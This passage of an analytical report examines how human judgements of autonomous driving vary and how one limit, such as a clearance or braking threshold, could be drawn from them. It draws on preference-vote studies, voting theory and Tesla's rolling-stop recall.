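| Over 90% | 0.8 to 1 | 763 | 45% |

In 763 pairs (45%), the winner got more than 90% of the votes. In 326 pairs (19%), it got at most 70%. If 24 people had voted on each pair by tossing a coin, the winner would have got at most 70% in about 94% of pairs, so people agreed far more than chance would explain.

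Helou and colleagues deliberately included both easy and hard comparisons, so these percentages do not describe ordinary driving. The average drive broke four of their 14 driving rules, and only about 4% of drives broke none. The simulated world was also simple. It was always sunny, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users did not react to the car.

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to get one verdict per pair. It gives each drive a score s such that drive 1 beats drive 2 with probability e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂), and the drive with the higher score counts as more reasonable. The median annotator agreed with these verdicts 84.1% of the time.

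The researchers then tested how well several models could predict the verdicts from the violation scores for the 14 rules. One was a rulebook that experts had written without seeing the votes. It correctly predicted 78.9% of the verdicts on the pairs it could compare. For the other 118 pairs, the researchers added a decision tree, a series of simple splits learned from the data. The other models included logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the violation scores, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

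| Model | All pairs | Winner had at most 60% | Winner had over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

All the models did little better than guessing on the closest pairs, where the verdict could easily have gone the other way. But human disagreement does not explain all the errors. The rulebook with the decision tree got about 13% of the clearest pairs wrong, even though people agreed on them. Those roughly 100 pairs made up a quarter of its errors. Chang and colleagues, who tested their own rulebook on the same votes, attribute much of its 20% error to variation between people, citing the 84.1% figure. That figure does not limit a model's score, since a model that always matched the verdict would score 100%.

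Accuracy also weights all errors equally. In one pair of drives, the car hit a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other, and 29 of 34 people preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. The rulebook produced the same ranking, but the random forest and the logistic regression both ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian higher.

### What the votes imply about limits

People can agree on every comparison and still disagree about the limit. If everyone prefers more clearance to less, people who accept 1.0 m will choose the same options as people who insist on 1.5 m. A comparison gives evidence about a limit only when the car has to give something up to respect that limit.

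Helou and colleagues found three such cases:

- The rulebook set a minimum distance from pedestrians on the pavement. In one drive the car changed lanes to keep that distance, and in the other it stayed in its lane and came closer. All 14 voters preferred the car to stay in its lane, which suggests that the limit was too strict.
- For pedestrians in the road, the required distance increased with the car's speed. Of 34 voters, 33 preferred a slower car that broke this rule by more to a much faster car that broke it by less. The limit should probably have depended more on speed.
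- The rulebook ranked driving on the correct side of the road above keeping clear of vehicles on the right. One drive strayed slightly onto the wrong side, and the other came far too close to a vehicle on its right. A strict ranking favours the second drive, but all 14 voters chose the first.

Helou and colleagues suggest solving the last problem by ignoring breaches of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. Wongpiromsarn's later rulebooks have thresholds that could be used this way.

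If 14 annotators vote unanimously, we can be 95% confident that at least 81% of similar annotators would make the same choice. Each case is a single pair, though, so the vote shows which way to move a limit but not how far.

Whether a limit seems too strict or too lenient may depend on who votes. The people who found the pavement limit too strict were all drivers watching a video. Someone walking along that pavement with a small child might have preferred the car to move over.

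### Preferences that change with the situation

Chang and colleagues' rulebook matched 80.9% of the verdicts. When they adjusted the numbers in its rules, such as the clearance thresholds, to fit the votes, accuracy rose to 81.8% on pairs they had not used for the adjustment. The gain is smaller than the variation between test runs, about two points, so the votes are weak evidence that the adjusted thresholds are better.

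The definition of a rule could matter more than its threshold. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's choice changed on 69 pairs and its accuracy fell by two points. When they added up the shortfalls in clearance to other vehicles, instead of using the worst one, the choice changed on only six pairs.

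Reordering the groups of rules separately for each of the 92 situations improved accuracy the most, to about 86%. Safety-critical rules stayed at the top, and the other four groups could move. This fits Chang and colleagues' view that priorities depend on context, but the gain may be exaggerated. With 24 possible orders and only about 18 pairs per situation, the best order would fit somewhat better by luck alone, and Chang and colleagues describe no test of the chosen orders on separate pairs.

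In one of Chang and colleagues' more persuasive examples, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The original rulebook favours an evasive move, such as a lane change, to restore the required distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attribute this to responsibility, because the pedestrians had closed the gap, not the car. If so, people may want a stricter clearance limit for gaps that the car closes than for gaps that other people close.

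Fixed limits also conflict with how skilled people drive. The NAVSIM benchmark, for example, fails a car on lane keeping if it is more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that trained human drivers failed this check in about 13% of the benchmark's test scenes. Some had briefly moved over to pass a stopped vehicle, which most people would call good driving.

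### Benchmarks that leave out close calls

Newer datasets tend to record less disagreement. Song and colleagues compared human drivers' paths with alternatives in 1,166 test pairs. The paper's main author alone labelled all of them and discarded any too ambiguous to judge. The author preferred the human driver's path in 91.7% of pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, and in 60.4% of pairs that differed only in progress. These labels may be consistent, but they cannot show whether anyone else would agree.

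In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the same pairs to test an AI system that decides which rules matter in a scene and then scores the driving on those rules. They first removed another 304 pairs, or 26%, as ambiguous. In a typical removed pair, both paths were safe, but the car crept forward in one and stood still in the other. They argue that forcing a choice between equally good paths adds noise when training or testing a model.

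Dropping ambiguous pairs is reasonable when testing a scoring system, but it discards information that someone setting a limit needs. A pair may be ambiguous because everyone accepts both paths or because half the public objects to each, and nobody can tell which once the pair is dropped.

Dropping close calls also raises a model's measured accuracy without improving the model. If Helou and colleagues had removed the 326 pairs where the winner got at most 70% of the votes, the random forest's accuracy would have risen from 82.3% to about 87%. The best version of DriveJudge scored 82.8% on filtered pairs, so its score is not comparable with results on a dataset that keeps close calls.

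For another dataset, Sun, Xie and colleagues asked a question more directly relevant to setting a limit. They selected clips of human driving that had scored badly under automatic rules and asked people whether the driving was reasonable in that situation. People judged only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second samples to be failures. This is good evidence that limits are too strict if they apply in the same way everywhere. But each sample has only one yes-or-no label, so the data do not show how many people would have answered differently.

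In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed every manoeuvre they considered acceptable in each of 1,768 driving scenes. Their lists were identical for 78.5% of the scenes, so they drew the line differently in about one scene in five. This is a strict test, since one extra manoeuvre on one list counts as a disagreement.

### Noise, context and real disagreement

People can split their votes even when they want the same thing. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of people comparing written answers, names three possible causes of split votes that are hard to tell apart: different opinions, low confidence, and careless or inconsistent work. Votes on driving videos can also split because people imagine the missing details differently.

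*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 7 of 20 people chose a path that hit a cyclist. All 21 participants rejected a path that hit a car, and 20 of them rejected one that hit a pedestrian. The researchers think the cyclist was hard to see in their simplified overhead view. Helou and colleagues had a similar problem, because their videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something.

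High agreement can also be misleading. Pohl and colleagues report that 84.9% of votes matched a ranking that put safety first, then ending close to the destination, then a short path. This doesn't show that people put safety first, because no pair made voters choose between safety and ending close to the destination, so a ranking that put the destination above safety also matched 84.9% of votes.

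Asking the same people twice would help separate noise from disagreement. Suppose 60% of votes go to drive A and 40% to drive B. A single round of voting could produce this split either because everyone is unsure and picks A with 60% probability each time, or because 60% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. If people are unsure, they give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas people with firm preferences always repeat their answer.

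If most people change their answer when they learn that the pedestrian walked towards the car, the difference comes from context, not from disagreement between people. The limit then needs another condition, because a compromise number would be wrong in both situations.

If people still disagree when the videos are clear, the questions are repeated and everyone has full information, they probably disagree about values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found this kind of disagreement among experts judging the safety of AI for mental health. Their ratings reflected different philosophies of treatment, which averaging could not reconcile. Beggiato and colleagues' one-year test showed that differences in ride comfort can last too.

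*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites DICES, a dataset in which demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement about safety. If the same is true of driving, a survey of one group could give the wrong answer for another, however many people it included.

### Passengers and the people around them

People inside and outside a car have reasons to want different limits. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) tested whether this affects how people distribute risk. A representative sample of 1,807 people from the German population saw a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and could move the car to any of 99 positions from left to right.

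The closer the car was to a road user, the more likely it was to hit them. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The overall risk was lowest in the middle, so anyone who cared only about avoiding collisions would have left the car there.

When both of the other cars had one occupant, people put the self-driving car almost exactly midway between them. When one had more occupants, people put the self-driving car closer to the emptier car. They accepted a higher chance of a collision to make the worst collision less likely.

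Some participants imagined riding in the self-driving car, so moving it away from the middle meant a greater chance of their own death. They still moved it, and Krügel and Uhl found no significant difference between them and participants who imagined the car was empty. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% knew that the middle was safest for the passenger, so confusion is unlikely to explain the result.

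This is encouraging, but it does not prove that passengers and bystanders want the same thing. For each unit of imbalance between the two other cars, observers moved the self-driving car by about 2.2 positions, and people who imagined being its passengers moved it by about 1.6. The margin of error on that difference is about ±1.6 positions, so passengers could be noticeably less generous than observers without the study detecting it. The passengers also only imagined a tiny risk, which is easier than accepting one. Krügel and Uhl note that the preference mentioned earlier for cars that put their passengers first comes from dilemmas in which a collision was certain.

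The size of the risk seems to matter in those dilemmas too. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, 2021) asked people to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choices shifted with the risk of injury to each side. Answers about certain death are therefore a poor guide to everyday limits, where the risks are small.

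Krügel and Uhl's participants gave a cyclist only slightly more room than a car with one occupant, and the difference was not statistically significant. They moved closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the car on the other side increased. These results are weak evidence of how much room cyclists should get on real roads. The main reason to give cyclists extra room is that they are much easier to injure, but this did not apply in the study because every collision was fatal for everyone. Krügel and Uhl also did not ask participants to imagine being the cyclist.

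Simulations suggest that the risk each road user faces could depend on whose viewpoint the car considers. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* compared a car that minimised only its own risk with one that also considered the risk from other road users' viewpoints. The second car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. Krügel and Uhl's participants might well accept that exchange as passengers. The simulations had no human participants, so they cannot show whether a cyclist would consider the reduction large enough.

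### Engineers, regulators and different countries

The people who write the limits may not share the public's view of them. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate automated vehicles. They asked for each expert's opinion on two crash dilemmas, then changed the details to learn which principles would make the expert keep or change that opinion. The interviews can reveal how experts reason. But because all the participants were experts and the questions were about crashes, the interviews can't show whether engineers would set a different following distance from the public or from regulators.

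The Reasonable Crowd study indirectly compares experts with drivers. Experts wrote the rulebook, including its clearance limits, and drivers then voted on videos and rejected some of the rulebook's results. The experts were stricter about pavement clearance than the drivers. The two groups may have different values, or the experts may have chosen a number without seeing how the car would behave. The study can't separate these explanations because the experts didn't vote on the same videos.

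These studies also don't compare countries. Helou and colleagues recruited people who drive in North America, and Krügel and Uhl surveyed people in Germany, but the questions were too different for a meaningful comparison of the answers. The roundabout recordings discussed earlier hint at national differences in courtesy, but they show what drivers do, and people may dislike the driving customs where they live.

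### What people believe about the car

Two people can accept the same level of risk and still want different limits because they disagree about how accurately a car keeps its distance, which engineers can measure. Suppose both tolerate a 1% chance that the car will leave a pedestrian less than 1 m of clearance. The one who thinks the car's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 m will want it to aim for 1.47 m, while the one who thinks the standard deviation is 0.3 m will want 1.70 m.

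*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) showed that people's beliefs about how well a car can drive affect their votes on its driving. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's preferences.) Before voting, one group watched a simulated car drive competently, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

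A single introductory video changed how people judged the same driving. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than people who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Each group had only 46 people after quality checks, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

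The limits people choose in a survey can depend on what they have recently seen. A company could obtain looser limits by first showing people its cars' best drives, and a survey just after a widely reported crash would probably produce stricter ones. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people a representative sample of the car's behavior before asking for their preferences. The same advice applies to choosing a threshold, and the answers may need updating as the cars improve.

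### Asking the people a limit affects

Much of the evidence about agreement comes from paid online workers, small surveys or researchers labelling their own data. The largest set of votes came from workers who were all drivers and who judged driving from videos. Their votes are good evidence that people often agree on which of two drives is better, but weak evidence about how much room a cyclist needs, because nobody was asked to judge as a cyclist.

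A better study would recruit people who mostly walk, mostly cycle, mostly drive or regularly use robotaxis, along with engineers and regulators, in at least three countries. On a test track, the same car, with a safety driver, would make passes at different speeds and at clearances from 0.5 to 2.0 m. Each participant would experience some passes from the kerb, some on a bicycle and some from inside the car. After each pass, they would say whether it would be acceptable on an everyday street.

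These answers would give a clearance limit for each person in each role. Researchers would repeat some passes two weeks later to measure noise, and they would vary who closes the gap to measure the effect of context. They would also tell a random half of the participants about the car's safety record to see how much of the disagreement comes from beliefs. If personal limits had a standard deviation of 30 cm, a study with about 140 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10 cm difference between two groups' averages.

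If people gave nearly the same limit in every role and every group, a regulator could rely on almost any large panel. If the same person wanted 1.0 m of room as a passenger and 1.5 m as a cyclist, the limit would depend on which role the survey asked about. If regular cyclists wanted more room than drivers even after riding in the same car and seeing the same safety record, a panel of mostly drivers would set a limit that many cyclists find unacceptable.

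## How can one number be drawn from differing judgements?

Some disagreement would remain even if researchers removed all the noise and misunderstanding from people's answers, but a regulation or a fleet of cars might still need one number. Getting a number from just one person is already difficult, because many studies only ask people which of two drives is better.

### Comparisons have no zero

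Helou and colleagues combined votes using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one drive to another depends only on the difference between the drives' scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore changes none of the predictions.

Suppose a passenger prefers a stop at 1 m/s² to one at 2 m/s² in 73% of comparisons, and a stop at 2 m/s² to one at 3 m/s² in 88%. By the model's formula, the gaps between the scores must then be 1 and 2, but many sets of scores have those gaps:

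| Peak braking | Scores A | Scores B | Scores C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 m/s² | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 m/s² | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If a score of zero or more means "acceptable", column A allows all three stops, B allows the two gentler ones and C allows none. More comparisons would measure the gaps more precisely but could never show which column is right.

A question about a single stop can show which column is right. If the passenger calls a stop at 2 m/s² acceptable half the time, its score is 0 and column B is right. The model then predicts that the passenger will accept a stop at 1 m/s² 73% of the time and one at 3 m/s² 12% of the time, assuming the passenger answers both kinds of question equally consistently. An absolute judgement like this is an anchor, because it fixes the position of the whole scale.

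### Where learning methods find an anchor

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) combines comparisons with yes-or-no labels. It treats the label "safe" as a preference for the drive over an imaginary "threshold trajectory" that lies exactly on the limit and has a learned cost of zero.

An anchor is not enough if the limit applies to an average. In many tasks one mishap leads to others, so a few drives have very high costs. Li and colleagues found that the standard model failed to capture this long tail and underestimated the average. Their remedy, a "dead zone", is to train the model to give unsafe drives a cost above some positive number δ, not just above zero. (This δ is not the tolerated probability in a chance constraint.) They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a target, push a box or press a button, with a cost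 of 1 for each collision.

| Task | Limit on average cost | Cost with the standard model | Cost with the dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push a box | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press a button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

In the button task, the standard model was slightly more accurate than the new one (82% to 80%), yet the robot trained with it exceeded the limit by 27%. A model can therefore judge drives well and still put the limit in the wrong place.

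The choice of δ also changes the real limit. In the target task, the robot's average cost was 27.5 at δ = 0.1, 18.5 at δ = 1 and 16.5 at δ = 2. Someone tuning δ could loosen or tighten the limit without appearing to.

In these tests, a program that knew the true costs and threshold labelled up to 20,000 queries per task. A person taking ten seconds over each query would need about 56 hours per task. The method lost its advantage in the target task when 30% of the preference labels were wrong. These results are good evidence that an algorithm can recover a limit from someone who already has one and applies it consistently, but they don't show that passengers have one.

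Comparisons also don't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A passenger who always prefers the gentler stop gives the same answers whether the harder one is slightly annoying or terrifying. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) addresses this by having a person sort drives into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and state the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The gap between good and bad might be twice the gap between bad and very bad. Sorting 30 drives into three equal groups gives 300 comparisons, and is much less work than making each comparison separately.

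The formula uses only the order of the groups and the gaps between them, so the label "good" does not set a fixed point. The method takes its fixed point from the robot's ordinary reward, which the designer must already know. It then learns how much to subtract for each kind of violation, which produces a penalty rather than a limit.

Limits can also be inferred from what experts do. Gaurav and colleagues assume that an expert who passes up a more rewarding option does so because it would break a limit. They fix the threshold in advance and adjust the costs until the expert's average cost falls within it. The number they pick doesn't matter, because scaling the threshold and all the costs together leaves the same plans allowed. But if the expert is more cautious than necessary, the learned limit will be too strict.

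In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) train language models for several goals, such as being helpful and harmless. They maximize one and set a minimum for each of the others. Because they don't know the right minimums, they regularly reset each one to a fraction of the model's own recent score. If the model wins 60% of comparisons on harmlessness and the fraction is 0.9, the minimum is 54%. If the score fell to the minimum every time, it could drop to 35% after five resets. Agnihotri and colleagues report steady progress instead, but setting minimums this way only prevents sudden decline and doesn't define what score is good enough.

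### The same number in different tasks

A threshold that suits one task may not suit another. When Li and colleagues applied a limit of 20 to every task, even a robot trained on the true costs had its return, a measure of task success, fall from 4.77 to 1.81 for pushing a box and from 8.96 to 2.62 for pressing a button. In three running tasks, where the limit rose from 5 to 20, returns improved by at most 7%.

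Researchers therefore usually set looser thresholds for harder tasks. The robot, for example, was allowed twice as many collisions when pressing a button as when reaching a target, because pressing the button was harder. Adjusting the limit this way makes sense for comparing algorithms, since we learn little from a limit that every algorithm meets easily or that makes the task impossible. But it is a poor way to protect people, because a pedestrian hit by a car is hurt just as badly on a complicated street as on a simple one. If a car can't meet the limit on a complicated street, it should drive more slowly there or stay away.

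### Five passengers and one limit

Suppose five passengers each have a clear limit on ordinary braking: 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 m/s². The company wants one limit for all its cars.

| Rule | Limit | Whose limit the ride may exceed | Who gains by exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest answer | 1.5 m/s² | nobody's | nobody |
| Four in five must accept | 2.0 m/s² | the 1.5 passenger's | nobody |
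| Median | 2.5 m/s² | the 1.5 and 2.0 passengers' | nobody |
| Mean | 2.5 m/s² | the 1.5 and 2.0 passengers' | everyone except the 2.5 passenger |

Using the strictest answer as the limit protects everyone's comfort but makes trips longer. A car that brakes steadily from 15 m/s reaches a stop line two seconds later at 1.5 m/s² than at 2.5 m/s². Five people sharing a ride might accept that delay, but the rule doesn't work for a large fleet, because among a million customers someone will ask for a limit near zero.

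A percentile rule, such as "four in five must accept", avoids giving one person control. The company must then decide how many uncomfortable passengers it will tolerate.

The mean and the median agree here only because the five limits are evenly spaced. If the two strictest passengers had limits of 0.5 and 0.6 m/s², the mean would fall to about 2.0 and the median would stay at 2.5. The mean also depends on how the limits are measured, while the median passenger stays the same. If the original five passengers gave their limits as stopping distances from a fixed speed, the average distance would correspond to braking at 2.3 m/s² instead of 2.5.

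### When exaggeration pays

Suppose each passenger wants the shared limit to be as close as possible to their own number, because a lower limit wastes time and a higher one is uncomfortable. If the limit is the mean of their answers, the passenger who wants 3.5 can raise it from 2.5 to 3.0 by claiming to want 6.0, or to 3.5 by claiming to want 8.5.

The others can exaggerate too. If the form accepts answers from 0 to 10 and everyone keeps adjusting their answers until nobody can gain by changing theirs, the three strictest passengers answer 0, the next answers 5 and the last answers 10. The mean is then 3.0. If the form accepts answers only up to 5, the mean ends at 2.5. Whoever designs the form can therefore change the resulting limit without changing the question.

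Exaggeration doesn't work under the median. The 3.5 passenger is already above it, so claiming 9 changes nothing, and claiming 1 would lower the median to 2.0. The median would also win a vote against any other number, for example by three votes to two against 3.0.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 how far this result extends. He assumed that each person has one ideal number and likes other numbers less the farther they are from it in either direction. He considered rules that use only people's stated ideals, treat everyone alike and never choose a number above all the ideals or below all of them. He proved that any such rule under which no one can gain by misstating their ideal must be equivalent to taking the median of the stated ideals and a set of fixed artificial votes, one fewer than the number of people.

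With five passengers, there are four artificial votes. Placing all four at zero gives the strictest answer. Placing three at zero and one at 10 gives the "four in five" rule, and placing two at each end gives the ordinary median. A regulator could also place all four at 2.0, which would keep the limit there unless all five passengers wanted it lower or all five wanted it higher. This would combine expert judgement and a vote without rewarding exaggeration.

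The median's drawback is that it ignores how much people care, which is also why it resists exaggeration. If a rougher ride would save three passengers two seconds each and make the other two sick, the median would still be one of the three's answers. The mean gives more weight to extreme answers, whether they reflect a real need or a false claim. A company could ask for medical evidence or charge for a gentler ride, but some passengers would find the request intrusive and others couldn't afford the charge.

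### A setting for each passenger

If the five passengers travel separately, each can have their own comfort limit, and nobody gains by lying about a setting that affects only their own ride.

*PersonaDrive* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combines three levels of urgency with three levels of comfort to give nine driving styles. Keeping these scales separate matters because a paramedic with a critical patient and a firefighter heading to a fire are both in a hurry, but only the paramedic needs a smooth ride. In a test, 13 participants matched driving to the right style 85.7% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing.

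All nine styles had to pass the same checks on speed, acceleration and jerk, and stay at least one second from a collision. This is a useful model for combining personal settings with shared limits. But the limits weren't absolute. If several attempts at a scene failed the checks, the researchers kept the best-scoring one. This does little harm when building a dataset, but a car on the road would need a safer fallback.

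### Tesla's profiles and the rolling stop

Tesla lets owners choose how its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, behaves. Axios' *Your Tesla could drive like a jerk* (2022) described three profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive. Cars set to Assertive followed others more closely, changed lanes more often and could roll through stop signs.

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety agency, NHTSA, the rolling stop feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it met seven conditions. The owner had to have enabled the feature in the profile settings. The car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, have a good enough view, and be at a junction where every road had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

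Tesla had introduced the feature in October 2020. Tesla met the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on a recall the next day and disabled the feature with a software update. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature. In its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla called the recall proactive, although it followed the two meetings.

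According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), Elon Musk said that "there were no safety issues" and that the cars slowed to about 2 mph. The seven conditions give some support to this defence, since many human drivers roll through stops with fewer precautions. But the conditions protect only people the car detects. At 5.6 mph the car covers 2.5 metres a second, so a full stop gives it more time to detect someone it has missed. The lack of known crashes is only weak evidence of safety, because the filing doesn't include how often cars used the feature.

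The filing justifies the recall by the risk of a collision. Green Car Reports' *Tesla vehicles recalled for rolling past stop signs* points out that rolling through stop signs is also illegal in most states. Speed at a stop sign is a matter of degree, and the law sets the threshold at zero, but Tesla had let owners choose a higher one.

Tesla still offers driving profiles, now five of them, according to its US owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. They range from Sloth, the default, which stays under the speed limit, to Mad Max, which drives fastest and changes lanes most often. The descriptions contain no numbers, so an owner can't learn from them how far over the limit a car might go. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reports that the agency asked Tesla for information after drivers said cars were speeding in Mad Max mode. The agency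 also said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law.

The Dutch version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a percentage above the speed limit instead of named profiles, and likewise makes the driver responsible for speed. A 10% allowance would permit 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. An inspector can check a percentage, but the system's behaviour in Europe has still drawn criticism. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group found the system speeding in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it around Brussels.

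The same answer about responsibility doesn't apply when a car has no human driver. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that in October 2026 the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. If the allegation is true, the responsibility can't fall on a passenger who merely ordered a ride.

### Personal choice within public limits

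Few driving settings affect only the person who chooses them. This limits the otherwise attractive compromise of letting people choose whatever affects only themselves and setting public limits on whatever affects others. A passenger who wants braking of at most 0.3 m/s² would make a car travelling at 15 m/s start slowing 375 metres before a red light, which would annoy the drivers behind. Tesla's profiles combine speed with lane changes, so an owner who wants a faster trip also imposes more lane changes on other drivers.

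Letting passengers choose within a range could solve much of this. Suppose they can choose any limit on ordinary braking within public bounds of 1.0 to 2.5 m/s², and their choice doesn't apply in an emergency. The passengers who want 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 get what they asked for. The other two get 2.5, which is gentler than they need. In normal driving, nobody's car brakes harder than they wanted, whereas with the median as everyone's limit, two people's cars could.

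The ends of the range still need a collective decision, and passengers shouldn't be the only ones to make it. Both ends affect drivers behind the car, since very gentle braking delays them and sudden braking endangers them. Limits on speed and clearance similarly affect pedestrians.

Defenders of faster profiles could reply that a car that obeys the speed limit while everyone else exceeds it may be less safe than one that keeps up with traffic. That may be true on some roads. If so, a regulator should publish a tolerance for those roads that applies to every maker, rather than let each owner choose how much risk to impose on other people.

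### Who should decide

Users have the best claim to decide about comfort, because nobody else can feel when a ride becomes unpleasant. They can also change their minds after a bad trip. But they can't consent to a risk on behalf of a cyclist.

Carmakers know the most about how their cars fail, can test several settings before choosing a threshold, and can correct a bad one in every car within days. Their weakness is that they sell to the people inside the car. Tesla offered its rolling stop for 15 months before deciding to remove it.

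A regulator can compare crashes across makers, hold every maker to the same limit and represent people who never bought a car. In the rolling-stop case, Tesla decided on a recall ten days after its first meeting with the agency. But regulators depend on makers for much of their information, and technical expertise doesn't determine how many seconds of delay justify a given risk to pedestrians.

That judgement is the strongest reason to involve an elected body. Legislators already weigh some people's safety against other people's time when they pass traffic laws, and voters can remove them. Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* (2022) shows why this matters, describing Tesla profiles that allowed behaviour most states had made illegal. A letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2022) after the recall accused Tesla of a long history of ignoring basic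 safety standards. But legislatures are too slow to revise a braking limit whenever software improves, and a majority can neglect a minority as the median does.

It probably makes the most sense for legislators to decide what burdens cars may impose on others, regulators to turn those decisions into numerical limits, and users to choose their comfort settings within those limits. Makers would decide how to meet the limits and report how often their cars break them.

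Researchers could test whether the public would accept this division. They could ask residents of several towns how much room a car should leave when passing a pedestrian. In each town, a regulator, a carmaker, an elected council and a vote that takes the median would each choose a number. The researchers would then pick a number that at least two of these procedures had produced, and tell each resident about one of the procedures that had produced it. Residents would say whether they accepted the limit, and could sign a petition to change it.

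The most informative answers would come from people who wanted a different number, since almost anyone will accept a procedure that gives them what they asked for. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% would take about 390 of these people per procedure. If acceptance depended mainly on how far the limit was from a person's own answer, the choice of procedure would matter less than the choice of number. There would be good reason to hold a vote if people accepted an unwelcome limit much more readily after one.

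The same trial could measure exaggeration. The researchers would tell a random half of a separate group of residents, before they answered, that the mean of the group's answers would set the limit, and tell the other half that the median would. If answers were more extreme under the mean, the researchers would know that people were adjusting them to influence the result.
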